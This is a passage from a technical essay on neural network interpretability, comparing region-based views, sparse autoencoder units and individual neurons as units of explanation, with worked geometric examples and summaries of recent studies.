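The class can still change within that last region, because the same affine map can give different classes to different inputs. Suppose the map gives the cougar a score of 5 + t and the cheetah a score of 2 + 2t. The cougar scores higher at t = 1, by 6 to 4, and the cheetah scores higher at t = 4, by 10 to 9, although the vector crosses no boundary. This is a problem for the lens as well as for the prediction, since Black and colleagues expected directions to keep their meaning under scaling inside each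 region.

### Objections and replies

Black and colleagues also posted the paper on the Alignment Forum on 23 September 2022, where readers raised several objections. One was that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its input space into regions. The exact mathematics therefore gives no reason to think that the regions have meaning, and the case that they do has to rest on the experiments. The controls with untrained networks are the natural answer to this objection, but those networks may have failed to show the effects for the reason already given.

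Another objection was that the direction view does not require a linear network. Features can be directions in each layer, with the nonlinear steps in between turning one set of directions into another. Sharkey agreed that a network could have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions, but maintained that a full explanation must include the nonlinear steps somewhere, since a linear model could not do what these networks do. Both positions are compatible with the matrix factorisation results. They disagree largely about whether a "unit" should describe what a layer represents or how the next layer computes with it.

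A more technical objection was that training should favour directions because transformers normalise their vectors. This rescaling would disrupt a feature tied to a region that the vector could leave when its length changed. Sharkey thought that reasonable and said the team had not considered normalisation much. He added that if every boundary passed through the origin, the regions would be unbounded and would "essentially be directions". Llama 3 comes close to this because its MLP blocks have no biases. Measurements in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also suggest that directions matter more, since the vectors in the models tested differed much more in direction than in length.

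However, normalisation removes only the vector's overall length. Suppose a vector is the sum of two perpendicular features of equal strength, so it points at 45 degrees to the first. If the first feature becomes three times as strong, the angle falls to 18 degrees, and rescaling the vector does not change that angle. Strengthening one feature can therefore still move the vector across boundaries, even when strengthening all of them by the same factor cannot.

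The number of regions is a practical obstacle. The 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT2-small could in principle form about 10⁹²⁵ codes, although the geometry excludes many of them. Real data occupy very few, and *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), an earlier attempt to interpret networks region by region, makes use of this in the training data. But if nearly every example has a region to itself, a list of occupied regions is hardly shorter than a list of examples. The researcher then has to group regions, and the clustering algorithm determines where one group ends and the next begins.

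The most damaging objection was that it is unclear how to combine features represented as regions. If "duck" and "sunny day" are directions, adding them gives a duck on a sunny day. Sharkey called the clustering approach "non-decompositional" and said that the single meaning of a small region could itself be a combination of features. The paper similarly concedes that clustering is like having a long list of features of which only one can be active at a time, and that the lens had not so far broken representations down into features that people could understand independently. Representing every combination of 20 properties that are each present or absent takes 20 directions, but 2²⁰ clusters, or more than a million.

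Black and colleagues suggested looking for a set of directions in the space of codes, so that several could be active at once. Sharkey expected such directions to share neurons and interfere with each other, so simply adding them would not always work. He did not yet know how to solve this problem. Black and colleagues were not sure whether the lens's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### From polytopes to larger regions

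Sharkey later experimented with sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. In the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), he explains that conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders helped lead him to a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations. Compressed computation, the disputed case of 100 functions on 50 neurons, comes from the paper that introduced this method.

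Other researchers kept the idea of regions but stopped defining them by activation patterns. One reader of the original post had asked why count boundaries instead of measuring how much the network's output changes between two points. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did essentially that in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They moved in 50 steps from one prompt's activation vector after the first layer to another's, and ran the rest of the model at each step.

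Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and the second two in the same one. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights showed almost none. But "very" and "in" differ in grammar at least as much as in meaning, so these regions may reflect which words can come next more than what the text is about.

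These regions appear to be far larger than polytopes. On a path that crossed one boundary between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign. Most of the boundaries that the polytope lens counts therefore seem to have little effect individually, and counting them would not easily reveal the few places where the output jumps. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence about the regions' size indirect. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

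The most developed version so far fits regions directly to the data. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained what statisticians call a mixture of factor analysers on 100 million residual-stream vectors from each layer they studied in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The mixture treats the vectors as a collection of up to about 32,000 overlapping clouds. Each cloud k has a centre μₖ and ten directions of its own, the columns of Wₖ, along which its points vary:

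x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here z holds the ten coordinates of x within the cloud. One cloud in Llama covers film and fiction genres, and its directions separate fantasy from television series and spy stories. Another centres on the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and for committees. These directions give regions some of the internal structure that plain clustering lacked, although a property that occurs in many clouds needs a direction in each. Some themes also spread over several clouds. In a sample of 670 clouds, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

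Shafran and colleagues compared this method with published sparse autoencoders. They split 50 activation vectors into parts with each method and measured how much of the total length belonged to parts whose descriptions fitted the context. The share was 96 percent for the mixture and 29 percent for the autoencoders. Some of that gap may come from differences in judging, because people compared neighbouring examples for part of the mixture's score, while a language model checked ready-made descriptions for the autoencoders.

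The tests that change a model's behaviour are harder to dismiss. In one, researchers had to find the part of a vector that holds a particular fact, such as a city's continent, and replace it so that the model's answer changed to match.

| Model and fact | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, position of the right answer in a quiz | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
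| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, position of the right answer in a quiz | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder on all eight combinations of model and fact, including four not shown here. The centres alone were enough for Gemma to identify the continent, language and country. Using only the centres cut its quiz score from 80 to 39, so some facts depend on a vector's position within its cloud as well as on which cloud it belongs to. Prompting steered the models' text best, but moving vectors towards a centre worked better than adding an autoencoder's direction in most settings, and roughly doubled the median score on Gemma.

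These clouds are defined by where real activations gather, without reference to any neuron's boundary. The results therefore support only part of what Black and colleagues proposed, namely that location in activation space matters. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* reaches a compatible view by studying curved structures, since any single line shows only part of a curve. Results from Gemma suggest that the different kinds of region may not coincide. Janiak and colleagues did not find their usual pattern of stable regions in Gemma, yet steering towards a cloud's centre brought the largest gain in that model.

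## Units of a sparse autoencoder are boundaries too

Shafran and colleagues compared their clouds with sparse autoencoders because these are the standard tool for finding features that don't line up with neurons. Sparse autoencoders rely on the direction view, but their units are ReLU neurons or close variants. Each unit has a flat boundary in activation space, so the problem of what a boundary can pick out applies to these units too.

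### How an autoencoder undoes superposition

Suppose a researcher has only the pentagon's vectors, which are pairs of numbers, and doesn't know which features produced them. An autoencoder with five units could recover those features. Its first layer, the encoder, can do the same computation as the pentagon's output units, which turns (1, 0) into (0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0). The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each entry by the corresponding unit's vector and adds the results. If the first unit's vector is (1.447, 0), the sum is (1, 0), and the only active unit has rebuilt the input.

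In general, unit i has encoder weights eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ, and the autoencoder computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the activation vector, x̂ is the rebuilt version and c is a shared bias. Nobody supplies the directions. Training finds the weights that minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)|dᵢ|

The second term is the sparsity penalty. It includes the factor |dᵢ|, the length of the decoder vector, because otherwise halving a unit's output and doubling its decoder vector would lower the penalty without changing anything else.

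The penalty also shrinks the outputs of units that should be active. If one unit reconstructs a feature of strength 1 with output f, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, which is 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest pre-activations for each input. Another variant, JumpReLU, leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

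In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used the method to find monosemantic units in a one-layer transformer, but many doubted that it would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million units on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token. One unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to discussions of brain science. Both also responded to relevant images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. When the researchers changed units' activations, the model's behaviour changed in ways that fitted the units' labels.

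"Scaling Monosemanticity" was the most influential demonstration that the method works at scale, but its autoencoders left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65 percent of the units in the largest one never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. To check the labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well the text that activated a unit matched its description. These ratings measure whether the concept is present when the unit fires, but not whether the unit fires every time the concept is present, which is harder for a single boundary to achieve.

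### Five points and two cuts

Suppose five concepts lie at the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in a two-dimensional activation space. Any ReLU unit that fires for the concept at (0, 0) also fires for at least two of the others. The unit's pre-activation at (0, 0) is its bias b, so b must be positive. Its pre-activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to 2b, so at least one of them is positive too. The same is true of (0, 1) and (0, −1).

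Two units can do together what neither can do alone.

| Point | x + y | ReLU(0.5 − x − y) | ReLU(0.5 + x + y) | Both on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | no |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | no |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | no |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | no |

The first unit fires where x + y is below 0.5 and the second where it is above −0.5. Together they identify the centre perfectly, but each looks polysemantic on its own because it also responds to two unrelated neighbours. Each unit responds more strongly to those neighbours (1.5) than to the centre (0.5), so a researcher who examined its top examples might never reach the centre.

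The F1 score measures this by combining precision (the share of a unit's active inputs that belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the five points are equally common, each unit alone has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1 for the centre, which gives an F1 of 0.5. No single cut can score higher on these points, but the two units together score 1.

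Training might not produce this pair, however. The four units ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) can reconstruct all five points exactly with at most one unit active at a time. This solution is sparser, but it represents the centre only by leaving every unit inactive, so someone collecting inputs that activate units would not find the centre.

### When cuts are enough

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out general conditions under which ReLU units can isolate a concept. They treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. The conditions use the convex hull of a set, the smallest convex shape that contains it. For points in a plane, this is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them.

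For a finite set of examples, one unit can isolate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the concept's examples does not overlap the convex hull of all the other examples. Several units that must all be on can isolate it exactly when the concept's hull contains none of the other examples. The centre of the five points lies inside the hull of its four neighbours, so one unit cannot isolate it, but several units together can.

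Some concepts can't be picked out by a single half-space or by an overlap of several. Suppose the concept consists of the four outer points. Any half-space that contains all four also contains the centre, and so does any overlap of such half-spaces. An autoencoder could still give each outer point its own unit, but a researcher would then have to know that the four belong together.

These are proofs that suitable units exist when one can choose the weights freely and use as many units as necessary. A concept that fills a smooth, rounded region with other inputs close by can require many units. Zhang and colleagues show that m cuts can reduce the excess error to order m^(−2/(r − 1)) in r dimensions. Doubling the number of cuts lowers this bound by 75 percent in two dimensions, but by only 9 percent in 16 dimensions.

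To see what training does in practice, they ranked the units of trained autoencoders by how well each one identified a concept. They then required the best two to be active together, then the best three, and so on.

| Concept | Type of autoencoder | F1 with one unit | Higher F1 with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded cluster in a plane | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven units) |
| Surrounded cluster in a plane | top-k | 0.441 | 0.958 (three units) |
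| Outer cluster in a plane | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 (three units) |
| Photographs of tench, a fish | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 (five units) |
| Sentences from one-star reviews | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 (three units) |

The surrounded cluster behaves as the theory predicts, but it is an easy case. The autoencoder had 16 units for two input dimensions and used an average of nine per input, so it was barely sparse. The scores also come from the best of ten training runs.

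The outer cluster is more revealing because a single flat cut can isolate it, and a unit in another of the autoencoders did so perfectly. A linear classifier also uses a single flat cut to separate tench, one of the ten classes of Imagenette photographs, from the other classes with almost no error. In these cases, several units compensate for boundaries that training put in the wrong places. So a concept that needs several units does not necessarily have complicated geometry.

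Adding units does not always help. Each extra unit can remove wrong examples, but it can also remove right ones, and in very sparse autoencoders the score usually fell from the start. The gain on the Yelp reviews was small, perhaps partly because each sentence was labeled with the rating of its whole review, even if it only mentioned where the restaurant is.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues left all tench photographs out of the training data. Units learned from the other nine classes could still identify the fish in combination. For ReLU, the F1 was 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61, compared with an F1 of 0.87 when training included tench. This is evidence that units work as reusable constraints, and that a set of them can identify a concept that no single unit is dedicated to.

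### Competing units add boundaries

Among the ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts in the photographs and reviews got their best score from several units. But when Zhang and colleagues compared both types of autoencoder, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single top-k unit. This appears to support reading units one at a time, but the conditions under which a top-k unit fires weaken that support.

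A top-k unit is on when its pre-activation is positive and also among the k largest. Unit i outranks unit j where

(eᵢ − eⱼ)·x + bᵢ − bⱼ > 0

which is another half-space. The unit's active region is therefore what remains of its own half-space after comparison with its competitors, and it can consist of several pieces.

A top-1 autoencoder for the same five points could have units with pre-activations x, −x, y, −y and a constant 0.6. At (1, 0), the first unit has the largest pre-activation, 1, so only it fires. At the centre, the first four pre-activations are zero, so the fifth unit fires. It fires throughout a square that extends 0.6 from the centre in each direction, which isolates the concept that no ReLU unit could. The fifth unit's encoder weights are zero, and the other four units determine the sides of the square, so changing any of them would change what the fifth unit detects. A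 label for a top-k unit can therefore be accurate even though the unit's own weights explain little about why.

The biases matter in this example because, without them, scaling an input leaves the ranking unchanged, so a unit can only distinguish inputs by their direction from the origin. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe the active region of a top-k unit as a union of hyperpyramids, the many-dimensional counterparts of pyramids. The active region of a ReLU or JumpReLU unit is a half-space. On clusters in a plane, no ReLU or JumpReLU unit scored above 0.5 for a cluster that a single straight line could not separate from the others.

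Top-k autoencoders also have a weakness: they use the same number of units, k, for every input. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Top-k autoencoders explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than its number of dimensions. ReLU autoencoders used more units for the more complex clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each design builds in an assumption about the shape of concepts and may miss concepts of a different shape. Their own design, SpaDE, gives each unit a prototype point and activates the units whose prototypes are closest to the input. It isolated both the easy and the hard cluster in the plane. Its boundaries are still piecewise flat, because the difference between an input's squared distances to two prototypes is a linear function of the input. SpaDE relies on the assumption that distance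 separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that its units can become too specialised.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger autoencoder often replaces one broad unit with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. A unit for mathematics might split into units for algebra and geometry. Several nearly separate regions then cover what one region covered before. This does little harm if the researcher notices that the pieces belong together. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, for example, two units respond to tokens that begin with the letter L, one for upper case and one for lower case.

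*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more serious problem. The same model has a unit that fires on most tokens beginning with "S" but not on "short". A unit for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder vector includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as the first unit's, but the "short" unit fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction. When the researchers removed the component, switching off the "short" unit no longer had a significant effect on whether the model could name the first letter.

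A small calculation shows why training favours this arrangement. The horizontal axis stands for "starts with S" and the vertical axis for "short". "Short" never occurs without the initial S, so the possible vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| | Unit for "starts with S" | Unit for "short" | Penalty at (1, 0) | Penalty at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | ReLU(x), decoder vector (1, 0) | ReLU(y), decoder vector (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
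| Absorption | ReLU(x − y), decoder vector (1, 0) | ReLU(y), decoder vector (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both versions rebuild all three vectors exactly. The second has a lower sparsity penalty, because at (1, 1) it uses one decoder vector of length √2 instead of two of length 1. The boundary of the "starts with S" unit has tilted from the line x = 0 to the line x = y, so "short" now lies on the boundary instead of inside the active half-space.

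In a toy model with four known features, Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but that absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. A more powerful autoencoder is therefore not a simple fix. A unit that appears to track deception, for example, could miss particular kinds of deception without any sign of this in its top examples.

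Zhang and colleagues repeated the first-letter task with 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 tokens. For each letter, they looked for the unit with the smallest active region that covered 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. That region roughly matched the set of tokens beginning with the letter in only 5 percent of cases. The unit for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and many units responded to tokens with the letter in second place, so these autoencoders had learned something closer to "the letter is near the start".

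Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. The unit may accurately reflect a distinction that the model makes and people don't. But labelling it "starts with b" would be wrong, and a limited test might not reveal the mistake. One rule for the "b" unit scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

The results also show that absorption can arise without the toy model's hierarchy, in which a specific concept lies inside a broader one. That hierarchy would place the absorbing unit's active region within the broader concept's, but about half the tokens that activated these units did not begin with the letter. Many of the units responded to a word together with its translations, such as "home" and "hogar". The two regions therefore overlap without either containing the other.

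### Many units on one curve

Sometimes several units belong together because they all describe one quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not the layout, so it has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

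Their crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, has ten units that respond to the character count, each within its own range. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two of the ten units are active.

A unit with a flat boundary can be active for a middle range of counts and inactive on either side if the counts lie along a curve in activation space. For example, if the counts lie around a circle of radius 1, a unit that fires when the vertical coordinate is above 0.5 is active only from 30 to 150 degrees, because its boundary cuts off that arc. If the counts lay along a straight line, the unit could not pick out a middle range, because its pre-activation would cross zero at most once.

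Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that a six-dimensional subspace contained 95 percent of the variation. In that subspace, the averages form a twisting curve. The ten units reproduce this curve well, with slight kinks near their decoder vectors. A linear probe also predicts the count accurately (R² = 0.985), so someone who had tried only the probe might have concluded that the count was represented by a single direction.

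Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace made the model's predictions much worse where a line was about to end but changed them little elsewhere. Replacing the vector's position in the subspace with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Each of the ten units has an accurate label, but a list of the labels omits that the units cover neighbouring stretches of one curve. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces and connections a "complexity tax" on the explanation. They could avoid much of it because they knew which quantity to look for. Finding a curve is much harder without knowing what varies along it, and in this case they had first learned where to look from the units.

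*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways for an autoencoder to represent a curved set. A fixed group of units can span a subspace that contains the whole set, or units can act as landmarks at points along the set. Landmarks are harder to interpret one unit at a time, because each one's meaning depends on its neighbours.

### Comparing the units with neurons

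SAE units are still easier to interpret than neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares published autoencoders with the models they were trained on. For each of four parts of speech, it selects the 80 units with the highest average activation. In Gemma-2-2B, about 38 percent of the selected units were common to all four parts of speech. The share was about 18 percent in an autoencoder with about 16,000 units, and lower still in one with 65,000.

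They also measured how differently each unit responds to different concepts. Their score is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For 14 categories of encyclopedia article, the score averaged 0.405 in the model, 0.621 in the smaller autoencoder and 0.680 in the larger one.

The test was to remove one concept while leaving the others intact. A method that dampens each unit according to how well it detects the concept worked better on the autoencoders in all 40 comparisons. Another method, which dampens an activation more when its value is typical of the concept, worked better in 38. Switching off the most relevant units completely worked better in only 19. The last result suggests that these units respond to other concepts too, and that how strongly they activate helps to distinguish the concepts.

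There are two reasons to read the scores cautiously. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the entries of a transformer layer's hidden state, which has no privileged basis, so there is less reason to expect meaning along its axes. Their separability score also gives a unit the maximum of 1 whenever all its activations belong to one concept, which can easily happen by chance for a sparse unit that fires on only a handful of inputs. The evidence that autoencoders help with removing concepts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they separate concepts by any particular amount. This evidence also does not show how SAE units compare with MLP neurons in tracing a network's circuits.

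### Features that sparsity cannot recover

Even if the direction view were correct, an autoencoder might not find the true features. Easily described units are weak evidence that it has found them, since autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can produce such units too. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified autoencoder that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They conclude that it generally fails to recover the true features unless these are so rare that at most one is active at a time.

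In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two nearly cancel. The autoencoder reads off 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

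The vector itself is ambiguous, as with features 1 and 3 of the pentagon, so this isn't a flaw in the autoencoder. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same vector.

Another of their examples shows a failure of the method itself. Three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so subtracting 0.3 from each gives the same vector with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A search for the sparsest exact explanation would find those two active features. The autoencoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0, which misses the second feature even though the vector contains evidence of it. The encoder makes one cut per unit in a single step, and the 0.2 is lost because the stronger feature pushes the second unit's pre-activation to zero.

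## The case for reading neurons as they are

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers have to train before they can read anything from it, and it makes its own errors. Neurons are already part of the original network, and everything an MLP block computes from its input passes through them. If individual neurons had clear meanings, researchers would have less need for a sparse autoencoder.

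### Cells, detectors and curves

The practice of examining units one at a time comes from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found some that fired for an edge at a particular angle. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in human patients that responded to very different photographs of the same person, in one case the actress Jennifer Aniston. However, a patient can view only a limited number of pictures, so such a cell may well also respond to things the experiment didn't include.

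Artificial networks are easier to test thoroughly. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau and colleagues used images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours, and checked whether a neuron's strongest responses fell on the area marked for any one concept. For many neurons they did. They then rotated a layer's axes, which preserves all the information in the layer but replaces each neuron with a blend of several. Fewer of the blends matched a concept, so the neurons' own axes matched concepts better than arbitrary directions did.

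In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied a family of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They tested these curve detectors on photographs and artificial curves, and later set the weights of such neurons by hand. The handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones, which is unusually good evidence that their explanation of the neurons was right.

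### Why thresholds favour the axes

The privileged basis that Elhage and colleagues describe should make features tend to align with the neuron axes, because a threshold distorts features that lie between the axes. Suppose a layer has to compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) for two features a and b. If each feature has its own neuron, the activation function computes both values directly.

If the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the neurons' pre-activations are (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. For a = 1 and b = −3, these are 2.83 and −1.41, and ReLU turns them into 2.83 and 0. Reading the features back along their own directions gives 2 and −2, but the correct values, from applying ReLU to each feature separately, are 1 and 0. The threshold has mixed b into the reading of a, and a network that needs the two values separately has to use more neurons to undo this.

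The argument establishes only a tendency, since rare features in the toy models still shared neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that activation functions such as GELU concentrate meaning in individual neurons only to some extent.

### A cat, a car and a V

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and others presented it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, and this example did a lot to turn researchers against reading neurons. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argues that he and much of the field had misread such examples.

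He now describes the neuron as detecting a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, V-shaped flames also activate it, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

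These extra cases are better evidence for the description than its neatness. "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to flames or a pool table, which "cats and cars" does not. If rounded shapes lower the neuron's pre-activation, its boundary roughly separates pointed shapes from round ones, and cats and cars are on the same side for a reason people can state. The dobermann is less convincing because its narrow muzzle is hardly round, and someone who had seen only the label might have guessed wrong.

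Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a more modest claim than that the neuron detects only V shapes. If it responds more strongly to a cat than to an equally pointed pool table, "V shape" doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

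Cammarata counts more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that detect a pose across several kinds of object. He thinks people missed them because they described neurons with lists of nouns, and he suggests trying to describe a neuron without groups of nouns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes much of the essay in his commentary *I Can See Everything*, includes a language example in which the label also came from closer inspection. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

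Other neurons respond to inputs that share no single property. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization, in which a developing neuron comes to detect new things, each related to something it already detects. He believes this, not superposition, explains most of the mixed responses that remain once the labels improve.

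The idea gives him a reason to study the network as it is, without first trying to untangle it. He expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, like a crossword, because a neuron's neighbours limit what it could plausibly be doing. Larger models should also help, since their neurons are narrower. One neuron he describes tracks the satisfaction of finding that a bargain was better than the expensive alternative. He speculates that understanding neurons in this way might be most of what interpretability needs.

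### How many neurons have one job

These results contrast sharply with earlier ones that Cammarata also worked on. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain each neuron in GPT-2 XL, based on text that activated it. A model then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanations were scored by how well these predictions matched the real activations, and few scored well.

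| Model and year | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons the researchers managed to interpret, out of 307,200 | 1.7 percent |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70 percent |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90 percent |

The 2023 figure of 1.7 percent is about 5,200 neurons. The 70 percent figure comes from Cammarata, who returned to the same model with modern AI tools, Hindustan Times reports. With a sample of 500, chance could move that figure by about 4 percentage points in either direction, much less than the gap between the two figures. But the criterion has also changed. A researcher may judge that a neuron has one main meaning even when a short description of it predicts its activations badly.

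The Qwen3-32B figure also differs in counting each sign of a gated neuron's output as a separate pole. If clean poles were distributed at random, about 81 percent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have two. Such a neuron could still have two unrelated meanings, one for each sign. Mowshowitz therefore warns against reading the results as a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 percent, although he considers the essay an important update.

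Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7 percent have two related jobs and between 2 and 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, but he calls the audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that it does not significantly change the big picture and that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

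Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on the definition. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of how a model processes ethical questions, treats a neuron that encodes both competitive sports and strategic competition as polysemantic. The paper warns that this neuron might fire for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, whatever the moral content. Cammarata could fairly call it a competition neuron with one main function. Both descriptions fit the same activations, but a researcher looking for moral reasoning needs to know that the neuron also encodes sports.

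Cammarata can also reply that some of the most discouraging evidence came from small models. For example, Anthropic's 2023 work studied a one-layer transformer whose layer had only 512 neurons. An autoencoder extracted more than 4,000 features from that layer, and one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If larger models have narrower neurons, such a layer is a poor guide to them. The rise from 70 percent in GPT-2 XL to 90 percent in Qwen3-32B suggests that neurons do get narrower in larger models, as far as neurons and poles can be compared.

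### Circuits made of neurons

Labels describe when a neuron fires, but they don't show whether neurons are good units for explaining what a network does. Researchers can test this by changing activations to look for a circuit, a small set of the network's parts that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. If neurons are good units, circuits made of them should be small.

Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) units. Most researchers had expected the neuron circuits to be larger. The team built the circuits by estimating each neuron's effect on the output from its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes.

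One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, in which a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". A circuit of about a hundred MLP neurons was enough to control this behaviour. Another task was to name the capital of the state that a given city is in, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

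This is better evidence than any collection of top examples, because it shows that the neurons affect behaviour. It also removes one practical argument for autoencoders. Arora and colleagues show that neurons are practical units for tracing a particular behaviour, but the neurons in a small circuit need not have a single meaning across all text. A hundred neurons could jointly control agreement, much as the 50 neurons for "a and b" jointly identified their pair, while each did something quite different in other sentences.

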